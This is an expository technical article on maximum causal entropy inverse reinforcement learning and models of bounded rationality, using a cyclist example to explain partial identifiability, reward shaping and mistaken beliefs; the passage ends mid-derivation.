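# Modelling bounded rationality in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning

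## What does the standard model assume about the person observed?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores how desirable each action is in each situation, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Engineers use it for tasks such as driving, where it is far easier for people to demonstrate the task than to write down what makes a drive good. Economists use closely related tools to predict how people will respond to a new price or tax. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application of IRL they know of is a model of route preferences that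 draws on 110 million Google Maps trips.

Behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. Someone who takes the long way home may enjoy the scenery, or may never have heard of the shortcut. To infer rewards from actions, an analyst has to assume a behavioural model, which is a rule by which the person observed, the demonstrator, turns a reward function into actions. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced the standard one, the maximum causal entropy model. In its usual form, this model describes a demonstrator who knows exactly how the world responds to each action, looks ahead to the end of the task, discounts the future at a constant rate, cares about the average outcome and not its spread, and strays from the best action only through random noise.

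People fit this description badly because their rationality is bounded. They hold wrong beliefs, plan only a few steps ahead, put off unpleasant things and dread losses. This matters because Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed mathematically that a very mild error in the behavioural model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Researchers have therefore built variants that relax the assumptions one at a time, mostly by editing the same few equations.

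### A cyclist at a junction

A cyclist who rides home every evening comes to a junction. The road takes 2 points of effort and always leads home. A shortcut through a yard takes 1 point, but on half the evenings the gate at the far end is shut. The cyclist must then either turn back, which takes 3 more points, or climb over, which takes 4.

This is a small Markov decision process, the model used in nearly all work on IRL. Its states are the junction, the shut gate and home. Its actions are the moves available in each state, and its transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action (here, the yard leads to a shut gate with probability one half). Costs are negative rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which can be set to 1 here because one evening is short. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

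A perfect planner never enters the yard, because the road carries a penalty of 2 and the yard carries 1 plus half of 3, or 2.5. Real cyclists sometimes enter it anyway, and a model of perfect planning cannot explain even one such choice unless the reward makes the two routes exactly equal.

### From feature totals to the soft Bellman equation

Ziebart and colleagues start from an assumption weaker than optimality. They describe each state and action by a few measurable features, such as trips through the yard or gates climbed, and suppose that reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights θ. Any policy that has the same average feature totals as the demonstrator then earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

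Usually no optimal policy produces the totals, but many random policies do. Ziebart and colleagues used a simulated helicopter to show how optimal policies can fail to match them. They generated five deliberately noisy hovering flights of 100 steps each and fitted them with an older method, which searches for costs that make the flights optimal. It performed poorly because no optimal flight matches the features of the noisy ones, whatever the costs.

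Among the random policies that do match, their rule is to take the one with the greatest causal entropy:

H = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Each term measures how unpredictable the next action is to someone who knows the current state. A policy that maximises the sum contains no regularity beyond what the feature totals require. Using this maximum causal entropy policy to predict actions also minimises a forecaster's worst-case average penalty over all demonstrators who match the required feature totals. The penalty for each action is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave it.

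The solution comes from Lagrange multipliers, the usual device for maximising under constraints, which put a price on each feature total. Those prices turn out to be the reward weights θ. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through the algebra. Setting the derivative to zero gives a policy in which the log probability of an action is, up to a constant, its reward now, plus the expected rewards later, plus the expected entropy of later choices. As a recursion this reads:

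π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Q is the value of an action, V is the value of a state, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the transition probabilities. The rule in the top line is the softmax. The two lines below it form the soft Bellman equation, so called because replacing the log-sum with an ordinary maximum gives Bellman's classic equation for optimal planning. The log-sum is at least as large as the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The calculation runs backward from the end of the task, and each pass is called a backup. If the task has no end, the backups repeat until the values converge, which they always do if γ is below 1.

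For the cyclist at the shut gate, the two Q values are −3 and −4. The formula gives V = −2.69 and a 73% chance of turning back, against 27% for climbing. One step earlier, at the junction, the road is worth −2 and the yard is worth −1 + ½(−2.69) = −2.34. The standard model therefore predicts that the cyclist will take the yard on about 41% of evenings.

These equations omit a temperature parameter, which sets how random choices are for given differences in value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) explains that analysts set the temperature to 1 by convention because they cannot separate it from the scale of the rewards by observing behaviour, since doubling both leaves behaviour unchanged. The paper also treats γ as known, because recovering it from choices takes further assumptions or other sources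 of information.

### Fitting the weights

Given a guess at θ, the log-likelihood of the recorded actions is a sum over every step of every demonstration:

log L(θ) = Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = Σ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)]

The transition probabilities contribute only a constant, because θ does not affect them. Along a trajectory most of the V terms cancel, each against the expected future value inside the Q before it. What remains, on average, is the total reward of the demonstrations minus the soft value of the starting state. The slope of this quantity in θ has a simple form:

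gradient = observed feature totals − feature totals expected under the current policy

So the best-fitting weights are exactly those at which the totals match, and maximum likelihood gives the same weights as maximum entropy. Gleave and Toyer attach two conditions to this result. If γ is below 1, the likelihood must be modified to give later actions less weight. The cancellation also requires enough data for the recorded state changes to follow the true transition probabilities closely.

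To fit the weights, the analyst starts with a guess, runs the soft Bellman equation backward to get a policy, and runs that policy forward to find how often it visits each state and action. The analyst then compares the policy's feature totals with those in the demonstrations, adjusts the weights along the gradient, and repeats the loop. When the reward is linear in the features, the problem has a single peak, so the loop cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum. Analysts often replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The entropy argument then no longer applies, though Gleave and Toyer report that the method still tends to work. The backward pass takes the most computation because it solves a whole planning problem at every update. In the classic algorithm, it also needs a list of all states and their transition probabilities.

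Suppose the cyclist went through the yard on 66 of 100 evenings, and only the yard's reward is unknown. With a starting guess of −1 for that reward, the model predicts 41 evenings, so the gradient is +25. The algorithm therefore raises the reward and stops when it is almost exactly zero, which means that, under the fitted model, the cyclist does not mind the yard.

### Why causal entropy replaced trajectory entropy

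The 2010 model corrected an earlier one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled drivers, whose recorded routes are noisy and imperfect, by maximising the entropy of whole trajectories. On a road map, where each turn leads to one definite place, this is the same as maximising causal entropy, and the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

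The equivalence fails when outcomes depend on chance. The entropy of a trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions, so maximising trajectory entropy favours actions whose results are hard to predict. Multiplying each trajectory's exponential by the probability of its chance events does not solve the problem. For the cyclist, the road then has weight e⁻² = 0.135, riding through an open gate has weight ½e⁻¹ = 0.184, and the two ways of dealing with a shut gate together add only 0.013. This model predicts that the cyclist chooses the yard on 59% of evenings, where the causal model gave 41%. Worse, it implies that the gate is open 94% of the time when the cyclist enters the yard, although it is actually open half the time whatever the cyclist does. Ziebart and colleagues describe the flaw as letting the agent ignore the randomness of the world by incurring a penalty,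 the logarithm of the event's probability.

They also compared the two models on simulated pursuit games, with three agents on a four-by-four grid whose moves sometimes failed. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' next actions better across six settings. The agents were optimal planners with randomly drawn planning horizons, so neither model had the advantage of having generated the data. However, the agents were programs, not people. The case against trajectory entropy rests more on the arithmetic, which shows that when outcomes depend on chance, the trajectory-entropy model assumes a preference for risk that the demonstrator may not have.

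### What the noise stands for

Economists derived the same equations without using entropy. In a dynamic discrete choice model, which John Rust developed in the 1980s, the demonstrator optimises perfectly, but the observer can't see everything that affects the choice. Each evening, every option carries an extra payoff ε(a) that the cyclist knows and the analyst does not, such as the effect of a headwind on the road or a friend who works in the yard. The cyclist picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). If the extra payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, then the probability that a given action has the highest total is exactly the softmax. If the draws also average zero, the expected value of the highest total equals log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). Using this expectation to compute the value of the previous step gives the soft Bellman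 equation.

Under this reading, the entropy term represents hidden payoffs. Given that the cyclist chose action a, the expected hidden payoff was −log π(a|s). People rarely choose an action that looks bad to an observer, and when they do, they probably have a good reason that the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence step by step and points out that, as a consequence, no amount of recorded states and actions can distinguish a demonstrator with hidden payoffs from one who values entropy for its own sake. Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone values entropy for its own sake, and prefer the hidden-payoff interpretation.

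Many users of the model instead read the noise as error. Gleave and Toyer justify the entropy bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, and *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) uses the inverse of the temperature as a score for how consistent a person's decisions are. For a single choice, the readings give identical probabilities and differ only in what they imply about the person. For a sequence of choices, they also give different probabilities, because a planner has to put a value on future noise.

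For example, the best option at the shut gate is worth −3, but the standard model values the gate at −2.69 because hidden payoffs may make climbing attractive tomorrow, and the cyclist could then choose to climb. This higher value makes sense if the noise represents hidden payoffs. If the noise represents error, the gate should be worth less than its best option. A cyclist who knows they will climb by mistake 27% of the time should value it at −3.27.

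The Boltzmann-rational model takes yet another line and leaves future noise out altogether. It computes the values of a perfectly optimal future,

U(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[maxₐ′ U(s′,a′)],

and applies the softmax to U. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the result as a form of noisy optimality. It is also the rule in Bayesian IRL, a method that infers a whole probability distribution over rewards. The demonstrator may slip now but plans as if no slip will ever happen again. For the cyclist the gate is then worth −3, the yard −2.5, and the predicted share of evenings in the yard is 38% against the standard model's 41%. (Usage is loose. Some papers call both models Boltzmann-rational.)

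The gap between the two models can be much larger than three percentage points. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025), a study of algorithms for training agents, gives an example with a continuous range of actions. One half of the range leads to a state where a tenth of the available moves earn 1 point and the rest lose 20. The other half leads to a state where every move loses 1 point. An optimal agent chooses the first half and gains 1 point. But the soft values of the two branches are −0.60 and −0.30, so the standard model gives the losing branch a probability of 57%, compared with 12% under the Boltzmann-rational model. The better branch has the lower soft value because few of its moves are worth taking, and the standard model counts variety as payoff. The risk of a bad move has almost no effect on the soft value, because such a move loses so many points that the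 standard model gives it practically no probability.

This is why *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates the two models. A causal-entropy demonstrator may take a suboptimal action with high probability, whereas a Boltzmann-rational one always gives the best action the highest probability. The choice between them can be harmless when the goal is only to predict behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues simulated a car mechanic who added Gaussian noise to the values of an optimal plan, which is close to Boltzmann rationality, and the standard model's error rate soon fell to the minimum that the noise allowed. The choice is more of a concern for an analyst who interprets the noise as error and wants to infer the reward itself.

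### Which mistakes the model can absorb

Under the softmax, the odds of one action against another are the exponential of the difference in their values. With two options, a person picks the worse one 27% of the time if it is worth 1 point less, 5% of the time if it is worth 3 points less, and less than 1% of the time if it is worth 5 points less. This already covers a good deal of human imperfection, because people are more careful when more is at stake. A model with a fixed error rate misses that.

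*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) defends the same formula from first principles, deriving the softmax policy and the soft Bellman equation from a set of axioms. The main axiom is that someone's relative preference between two actions should not depend on what other actions are available. This is attractive as a norm, but it fails to describe people in familiar cases. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) gives an example with three paths of equal reward, two of which share nearly all their length. A traveller would see two real options and split evenly between them, so each of the near-duplicates would get a probability of a quarter. The standard model gives every path a third. The paper's more general entropy measure removes the problem, and it predicted real taxi routes better than the standard one.

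Systematic mistakes are a deeper problem than random noise, which scatters choices around the action with the highest soft value but can never make another action more common. The cyclist in the earlier example took the yard on 66 evenings in 100. Suppose the yard carries a penalty of 1 point for this person, as in the original example, but they believe that the gate is shut only one evening in eight. With that belief in place of the true odds, the soft Bellman equation predicts the yard 66% of the time. The standard model assumes that the cyclist knows the true odds, so it reproduces the same 66% by setting the penalty to zero. It fits the data perfectly with the wrong reward, and nothing in these data would reveal the error. If the cyclist learned how often the gate is really shut, the share would drop to 41%, while the fitted model would still predict 66%.

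Each repair to the model changes a different part of the equation Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]. To model mistaken beliefs, the analyst replaces the true transition probabilities in E with the ones the demonstrator believes, called their internal dynamics, and tries to learn these too. A short planning horizon limits the number of backups. With no backup beyond the junction, the cyclist compares −1 with −2 and enters the yard 73% of the time, despite having accurate beliefs and no liking for yards. To model inconsistent discounting, the analyst changes the weights that repeated multiplication by γ gives to later rewards, so that a cyclist can decide at lunchtime to take the road and then turn into the yard at six. For sensitivity to risk, the analyst replaces the plain average E, so that a shut gate can count for more or less than its probability warrants. When researchers do not know in advance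 what form the bias takes, some discard the recursion and train a neural network to replace the whole planning rule.

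## What can choices reveal about reward under the standard model?

Suppose an analyst watches the cyclist for so many evenings that sampling error disappears. The analyst then knows the exact policy, in which the cyclist takes the yard on 41% of evenings and, on finding the gate shut, turns back 73% of the time. Many reward functions still fit this policy, a condition called partial identifiability.

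The cause is the softmax, in which the odds between two actions, a and b, depend only on the difference in their values:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

Choices reveal how much the values of actions in the same state differ, but not the values themselves. At the shut gate, the odds show that turning back is worth 1 point more than climbing, but the two values could be −3 and −4 or 7 and 6.

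### Shifting reward between states

Because the levels are open, an analyst can move reward around without changing behaviour. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and define a new reward:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This change is potential shaping. If we assume that V′ = V − Φ and substitute this into the soft Bellman equation, the future potentials cancel, which gives Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the log-sum-exp also falls by Φ(s), which confirms the assumption, and the softmax probabilities stay the same.

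Conversely, if two rewards produce the same policy, then Q₁ − V₁ = Q₂ − V₂, because both sides equal log π. Substituting r = Q − γ E[V(s′)] shows that the rewards differ by potential shaping with Φ = V₁ − V₂. So with the discount factor and dynamics given, the policy determines the reward up to shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and its restatement for the entropy model to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

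If the shut gate in the cyclist example has a potential of −2 and the other potentials are zero, the reward for turning back changes from −3 to −1, for climbing from −4 to −2, and for the yard from −1 to −2. The original and new cyclists behave identically, although the original hardly minds the yard and hates dealing with a shut gate, while the new one dislikes the yard as much as the road and finds the gate a minor nuisance.

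Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of shaping when the task never ends. It matters here because the yard route sometimes takes two moves, and a bonus for every move would make that route more attractive. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, constant shifts are harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled.

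Besides the ambiguity from shaping, choices cannot separate temperature from reward scale, so someone with strong preferences and very noisy choices looks the same as someone with weak preferences and careful choices. A wrong guess about the temperature does little damage because it only rescales the inferred reward, which preserves the ranking of all policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a wrong temperature is the only error in the behavioural model for which the standard model guarantees a correct ranking.

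### A reward that fits any policy

One reward function fits every policy that gives each action some chance:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

To check, suppose all future values are zero. Then Q equals the reward, log π, and V = log Σ π = log 1 = 0, as supposed. The predicted policy is exp(log π) = π. The dynamics and the discount factor affect only the future values, which are zero, so the fit is perfect whatever they are. van der Laan and colleagues show that this reward is a shaped version of the true one. In the notation above, the potential is Φ = V, where V is the value function under the true reward.

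A person with this reward would have no reason to plan, because no state is worth more than another. So the same choices are compatible with careful planning and with no planning. An unrestricted reward therefore also adds nothing to prediction in the environment where the analyst collected the data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting action probabilities directly, even on a finite sample.

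The differences appear when the environment changes. Suppose the owner of the yard starts shutting the gate one evening in eight instead of one in two, and the cyclist knows this.

| Reward function | Road | Yard | Turn back | Climb | Yard share, gate shut 1 in 2 | Yard share, gate shut 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 41% | 66% |
| Shaped | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 41% | 48% |
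| log π | −0.54 | −0.88 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 41% | 41% |

Other shaped rewards can produce any prediction. If the shut gate has potential c, the value of the yard under the new odds is −1.34 + 0.375c, and c can be any number. A smaller change in the odds shrinks the multiplier on c but doesn't remove it. This is why *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* can prove that, after any change in the dynamics, however slight, some rewards that fitted the old behaviour perfectly will rank policies as wrongly as possible. The same is true of a change in the discount factor in any environment where actions affect what happens next. These are worst cases over all compatible rewards. A sensible algorithm may pick a better reward, but it can't use the choice data to decide which one to pick.

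The shaping fails to cancel under new dynamics because the table assigns ½c to every visit to the yard, which is the average under the old odds. If the analyst attached c to the event of finding the gate shut, the shaping would cancel under any odds. Behaviour in one environment isn't enough to tell a penalty for shut gates from a flat penalty for the yard that is equal on average.

### Counting the unknowns

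In a problem with 10 states and 4 actions in each, the data supply only 30 free numbers from which to infer 401 unknowns. The policy has 40 probabilities, but the four in each state add up to one, so only 30 are free. The unknowns are the 40 values of an unrestricted reward, the discount factor, and 360 probabilities for the demonstrator's internal dynamics, which are its beliefs about where each action leads. Each of the 40 state-action pairs needs ten of these probabilities, of which nine are free.

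Rawat and Rust's formula gives 431 for the same problem. They count only the 30 rewards that remain unknown after an analyst assumes one in each state, rather than all 40. They also count all 400 transition probabilities, although 40 of them follow from the rest.

If the analyst knows the discount factor and the beliefs, the shortfall drops to 10 numbers, one potential for each state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same count for a single observed expert.

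### How a reward can absorb a bias

The 40 numbers in an unrestricted reward are more than enough to imitate a bias. Take a demonstrator who plans badly in some way but still chooses by softmax over some set of action values, Q̂. These may come from false beliefs, a short planning horizon or an exaggerated fear of losses. Now define

r′(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − γ E[log Σₐ′ exp Q̂(s′,a′)]

where E uses the true transition probabilities. This is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward, so Q̂ satisfies it by construction. A standard planner with reward r′ has exactly the action values Q̂, and therefore behaves exactly like the biased demonstrator with reward r. The altered reward r′ is the compensating reward. Cao and colleagues prove the general fact behind it: for any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any state values one cares to choose, exactly one reward makes both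 correct.

When the bias is a false belief, the compensating reward equals the true reward plus the amount by which the demonstrator overestimates the discounted future value of each action. The cyclist who wrongly believes that the gate is shut one evening in eight overestimates the yard by 1.01 points. Adding this to the true reward of −1 gives about 0.01, which is why this cyclist earlier appeared not to mind the yard under the standard model. The cyclist who looks no further than the junction ignores the gate and overestimates the yard by 1.34 points. The compensating reward is therefore +0.34, so this cyclist appears to like riding through the yard under the standard model.

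With an unrestricted reward and data from one environment, therefore, no extension of the standard model can improve the fit to a stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state). The standard model already reproduces every action probability, and no model can assign the data a higher average likelihood than the true probabilities do. If behaviour also depends on the hour or on past events, the state must include them for the argument to apply. The same freedom in choosing the reward underlies an impossibility result for methods that try to learn the planning rule itself.

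### When an extension can improve the fit

An extension can fit better than the standard model only if something stops the reward from compensating. Suppose the analyst gives the cyclist a single weight, θ, on effort, so that the four rewards become −2θ for the road, −θ for the yard, −3θ for turning back and −4θ for climbing. The cyclist with the false belief enters the yard on 66% of evenings and turns back from a shut gate 73% of the time. θ must be 1 to match the behaviour at the gate, but the standard model then predicts only 41% for the yard. No positive weight raises that prediction above 59%. If the analyst also estimates the chance of a shut gate that the cyclist believes in, θ = 1 and a chance of one in eight fit both percentages exactly.

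So letting the belief vary improves the fit only because the analyst has ruled out a special liking for yards. If the cyclist does like yards and knows the true odds, the analyst will still infer a false belief from the restricted model. It is just as easy to make the reverse error and mistake a belief for a preference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when a model omits relevant states, the learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints, and that claims about behaviour need assumptions beyond predictive fit.

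Restrictions on the reward can make the standard model testable and help identify the reward. A reward built from few features has fewer weights than there are observed choice probabilities. In the larger problem, a reward that depends only on the state has 10 numbers and the policy has 30, so the standard model can fail in 20 independent ways. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which data from one environment are enough to recover a state-only reward, or a reward that stays the same as a deadline approaches. Analysts can also require one reward to explain several tasks, which can determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough.

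The analyst can also leave the reward unrestricted and test its predictions in an environment with different transition probabilities. The compensating reward no longer compensates there, because the analyst calculated it for the original probabilities.

### Identifiability cost and estimation error

Even with unlimited data, adding a parameter to the behavioural model may make the observed choices consistent with reward functions that the old model would exclude. These extra reward functions are the loss of identifiability due to that parameter.

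The cyclist in the earlier example takes the yard on 41% of evenings. If only the yard's reward is unknown and the analyst knows that the cyclist has accurate beliefs, the reward must be −1. If just one belief is also unknown, so that the cyclist's believed chance of a shut gate could be anything from 0 to 1, the reward could be anything from −2.34 to +0.34.

In the problem with 10 states, the rewards compatible with the choices can vary in 10 independent directions when the beliefs are known. Leaving the discount factor unknown adds at most one more. If all the beliefs are unknown, the rewards can vary in all 40 directions, though only within limits, because the expected value of the next state must lie between the values of the worst and best states. Restricting the reward can remove this extra ambiguity entirely. In the example with a single weight on effort, the choices at the gate determine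 θ, and the yard share then determines the belief.

More data reduces estimation error but does not narrow the range from −2.34 to +0.34. If the analyst knows everything else, the standard error of the yard's estimated value is about 0.2 points after 100 evenings and about 0.02 after 10,000. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the reward weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so four times the data halves the typical error. But they measure error by its effect on the fit, which gives no weight to changes that leave behaviour the same, so their guarantee does not cover the shaping directions.

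The two problems are easy to confuse in small samples. If the analyst also penalises extreme rewards, a roughly correct model of someone's bias can stabilise the estimates for rarely visited states and improve predictions of choices left out of the fitting. These improvements shrink as the data grow, and they are little evidence of whether the analyst has found the right reward.

### Choosing one reward from many

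Analysts who need a single answer impose a normalisation, a rule that selects one reward from the compatible set. Economists usually choose an anchor action in each state and assume that they know its reward, often zero. In the larger problem this supplies the ten missing numbers. Write a₀ for the anchor action. Its value is its known reward plus the expected future, and the softmax links that value to V, so

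V(s) = r(s,a₀) + γ E[V(s′)|s,a₀] − log π(a₀|s)

This gives one linear equation per state, and together the equations determine V. Adding log π to V gives Q, and subtracting the discounted expected future value from Q gives the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward in each state under some reference policy is enough to determine the rewards. A common choice is to require the rewards for the actions in each state to sum to zero.

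Some anchors are believable, such as the one in a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, described by Rawat and Rust. There the anchor is to stop reading, which has a payoff of zero and no payoffs afterwards. Many other anchors are only conventions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes that applied work commonly sets one action's payoff to zero because data on payoffs are rarely available, and that doing so can change both the other estimates and the predictions.

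A false anchor doesn't worsen the fit, but it can make predictions wrong when conditions change. Suppose the analyst correctly puts the road at −2 but assumes no penalty for turning back from a shut gate, when the true penalty is 3 points. The fitted rewards are then −1 for climbing and −2.5 for the yard, and the model still predicts 41% exactly. But the fitted reward also makes a shut gate worth +0.31, slightly better than being home. So if the owner leaves the gate open more often, the model predicts that use of the yard will fall to 39%, when it would actually rise to 66%.

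*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) offers a test. A prediction can come from the data only if it is the same for every reward that the model treats as equivalent. If it varies, it depends on the normalisation. The yard share under new odds fails this test, but the yard share after the owner puts spikes on the gate, so that nobody can climb it, passes. All three rewards in the table, and the one from the false anchor, predict that use of the yard will fall from 41% to 38%. Removing an option does not change the transition probabilities of the remaining actions, so the potentials still cancel.

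Shaping also leaves differences in value between policies unchanged, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. For example, a cyclist who always took the road would gain 0.26 points an evening over current behaviour, excluding hidden payoffs, whether the analyst uses the original reward or log π. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) therefore overstate the problem in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* when they write that knowing rewards only up to shaping makes counterfactual analysis impossible.

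Percentage changes depend on which reward function is used. The same 0.26-point reduction in costs is 12% under the original reward and 33% under log π. Gao compares this to a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, a rise of 1,000% in Celsius and 3.6% in Kelvin.

Choice data determine fewer predictions when other people react to a change. A known toll on the road passes Gao's test for a lone cyclist, because it changes a reward by a known amount and doesn't affect the dynamics. In a model of competing firms, a similar change in payoffs also alters what rivals do, which changes the transition probabilities each firm faces. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that the data may then fail to determine the effect of the change, even when they would determine it for a single decision-maker.

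## Can a person's mistaken beliefs about the world be learned along with the reward?

A cyclist who thinks the gate is shut one evening in eight plans with one set of odds and rides through another. With the demonstrator's internal dynamics, T̂, in place of the true transition probabilities, T, the soft Bellman equation becomes:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the softmax and the log-sum are unchanged. The true probabilities T still determine which states the demonstrator reaches, so in a recording, the actions reflect T̂ and the changes of state reflect T.

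The standard model sets T̂ equal to T. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. It is convenient because an analyst with enough data can measure T directly and then treat the beliefs as known. Without it, the analyst has to infer from people's actions both what they want and what they expect.

### Estimating both at once

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the problem in its most general form. They treat the reward, the demonstrator's beliefs and the true dynamics as three unknowns, give each its own parameters, and look for the values that make the whole recording most likely:

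log L = Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ; r, T̂) + Σ log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

To climb this function, the analyst needs to know how the value of each action responds to a small change in any parameter. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation gives the answer:

∂Q(s,a) = ∂r(s,a) + γ Σ ∂T̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) E[∂Q(s′,a′)]

The ∂r term is the direct effect on the reward. The ∂T̂ term is the effect of expecting different states to follow, weighted by the values of those states. The last term carries back the effects on later choices, averaged over the current policy. Herman and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation always converges to a single answer. The algorithm then increases the likelihood in repeated steps, as in the standard model, but updates all the parameters at once.

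T̂ appears only in the first sum of the likelihood. However often the analyst sees the gate open or shut, those observations help estimate T but not what the cyclist expects. The analyst must infer both r and T̂ from the actions alone, which usually isn't possible.

Suppose the analyst knows every reward except the yard's for the cyclist who enters the yard on 66% of evenings. Let y be the yard's reward and q the cyclist's believed chance that the gate is shut. The value of the yard is then y − 2.69q, and the cyclist's choices imply that it equals −1.34. Any values of y and q that satisfy this equation fit the choices perfectly. Raising the believed risk by 10 percentage points and the yard's reward by 0.27 points therefore leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

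Gradient ascent stops at the first of these pairs it reaches, so the result depends on where it starts. From y = −1 and q = ½, it stops at about y = −0.88 and q = 17%, which describes a badly misinformed cyclist. From y = 0 and q = ½, it barely moves, which describes a cyclist who knows the odds and doesn't mind the yard.

Herman and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs were correct. Their simulated traveller crossed a grid based on satellite images. Moves succeeded 80% of the time in open country but only 30% in forest, so the traveller had to weigh short cuts through the trees against longer, safer routes. The algorithm estimated 45 transition parameters jointly with the weights on two reward features. The methods it was compared with, including the standard model, estimated the transitions from the recording first and then fitted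 the reward. The joint method predicted the traveller's behaviour better and needed far fewer demonstrations. It remained more accurate when the researchers applied the fitted models to a new map.

The gain comes from using actions as evidence about the world. If a traveller who knows the area keeps walking around a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross, even if the recording contains no attempt to cross it. But this inference works only because the traveller's beliefs are accurate. The experiments therefore support joint estimation as a way to learn the true dynamics from little data, but they do not test whether it can find a false belief.

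### Wanting an outcome that nobody foresaw

For a false belief, the compensating reward is:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ [T̂(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a)] V̂(s′)

Here V̂ is the value of each state as the demonstrator calculates it.

Suppose a hundred visitors to a town have all read an old guidebook that lists a bakery at the end of a lane. The walk costs 1 point, the bakery is worth 3, and staying in the square is worth 0. The visitors therefore value the lane at 2 points, and 88 of them take it. But the bakery has closed, and the lane now ends at a canal that none of them cares about.

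The added term is 3 points, the value of the bakery minus that of the canal. An analyst who assumes that the visitors know where the lane goes has to explain those 3 points some other way. If the fitted reward depends only on the places people reach, and the penalty for the walk is known, the 3 points are added to the canal's value. The model then fits the choices perfectly, but it implies that the visitors wanted to see a canal they did not know was there. A tour operator who relied on it would run buses to the canal, when the visitors wanted the bakery. If the town put up a sign saying that the bakery had closed, the fitted model would still predict 88 walkers, but only 27 would go.

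Optimism always makes people appear to value whatever really happens to them. Pessimism does the reverse. Someone who wrongly thinks a path floods will seem to dislike the place it leads to, or to be unusually averse to risk.

### Learning the beliefs first

Analysts can avoid this trade-off if they know the reward in some tasks. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, learn a person's internal dynamics from tasks with known rewards and use those dynamics to infer the reward in a new task. They also assume that they know the real dynamics and that the person's beliefs stay fixed during the recording. The second assumption is reasonable for someone who still finds a machine unintuitive after practising with it, but not for the visitors in the town, who will learn about the bakery on their first walk.

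The method, inverse soft Q-learning, gives each task i its own action values Qᵢ, and all tasks share one set of beliefs T̂. It looks for the values and beliefs that solve

minimise −Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a|s), subject to δᵢ(s,a) = 0 for every task, state and action,

where δᵢ is the soft Bellman error:

δᵢ(s,a) = Qᵢ(s,a) − Σ T̂(s′|s,a) [Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

Rᵢ is the known reward, which here may also depend on the next state. Minimising the first expression fits the action values to the recorded choices. The constraint requires those values to be the ones a planner with beliefs T̂ would calculate. Without the constraint, the algorithm could fit the choices with arbitrary values and learn nothing about beliefs.

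Satisfying the constraint exactly would mean solving a planning problem at every update. Reddy and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the squared error:

cost = −Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Σ δᵢ(s,a)²

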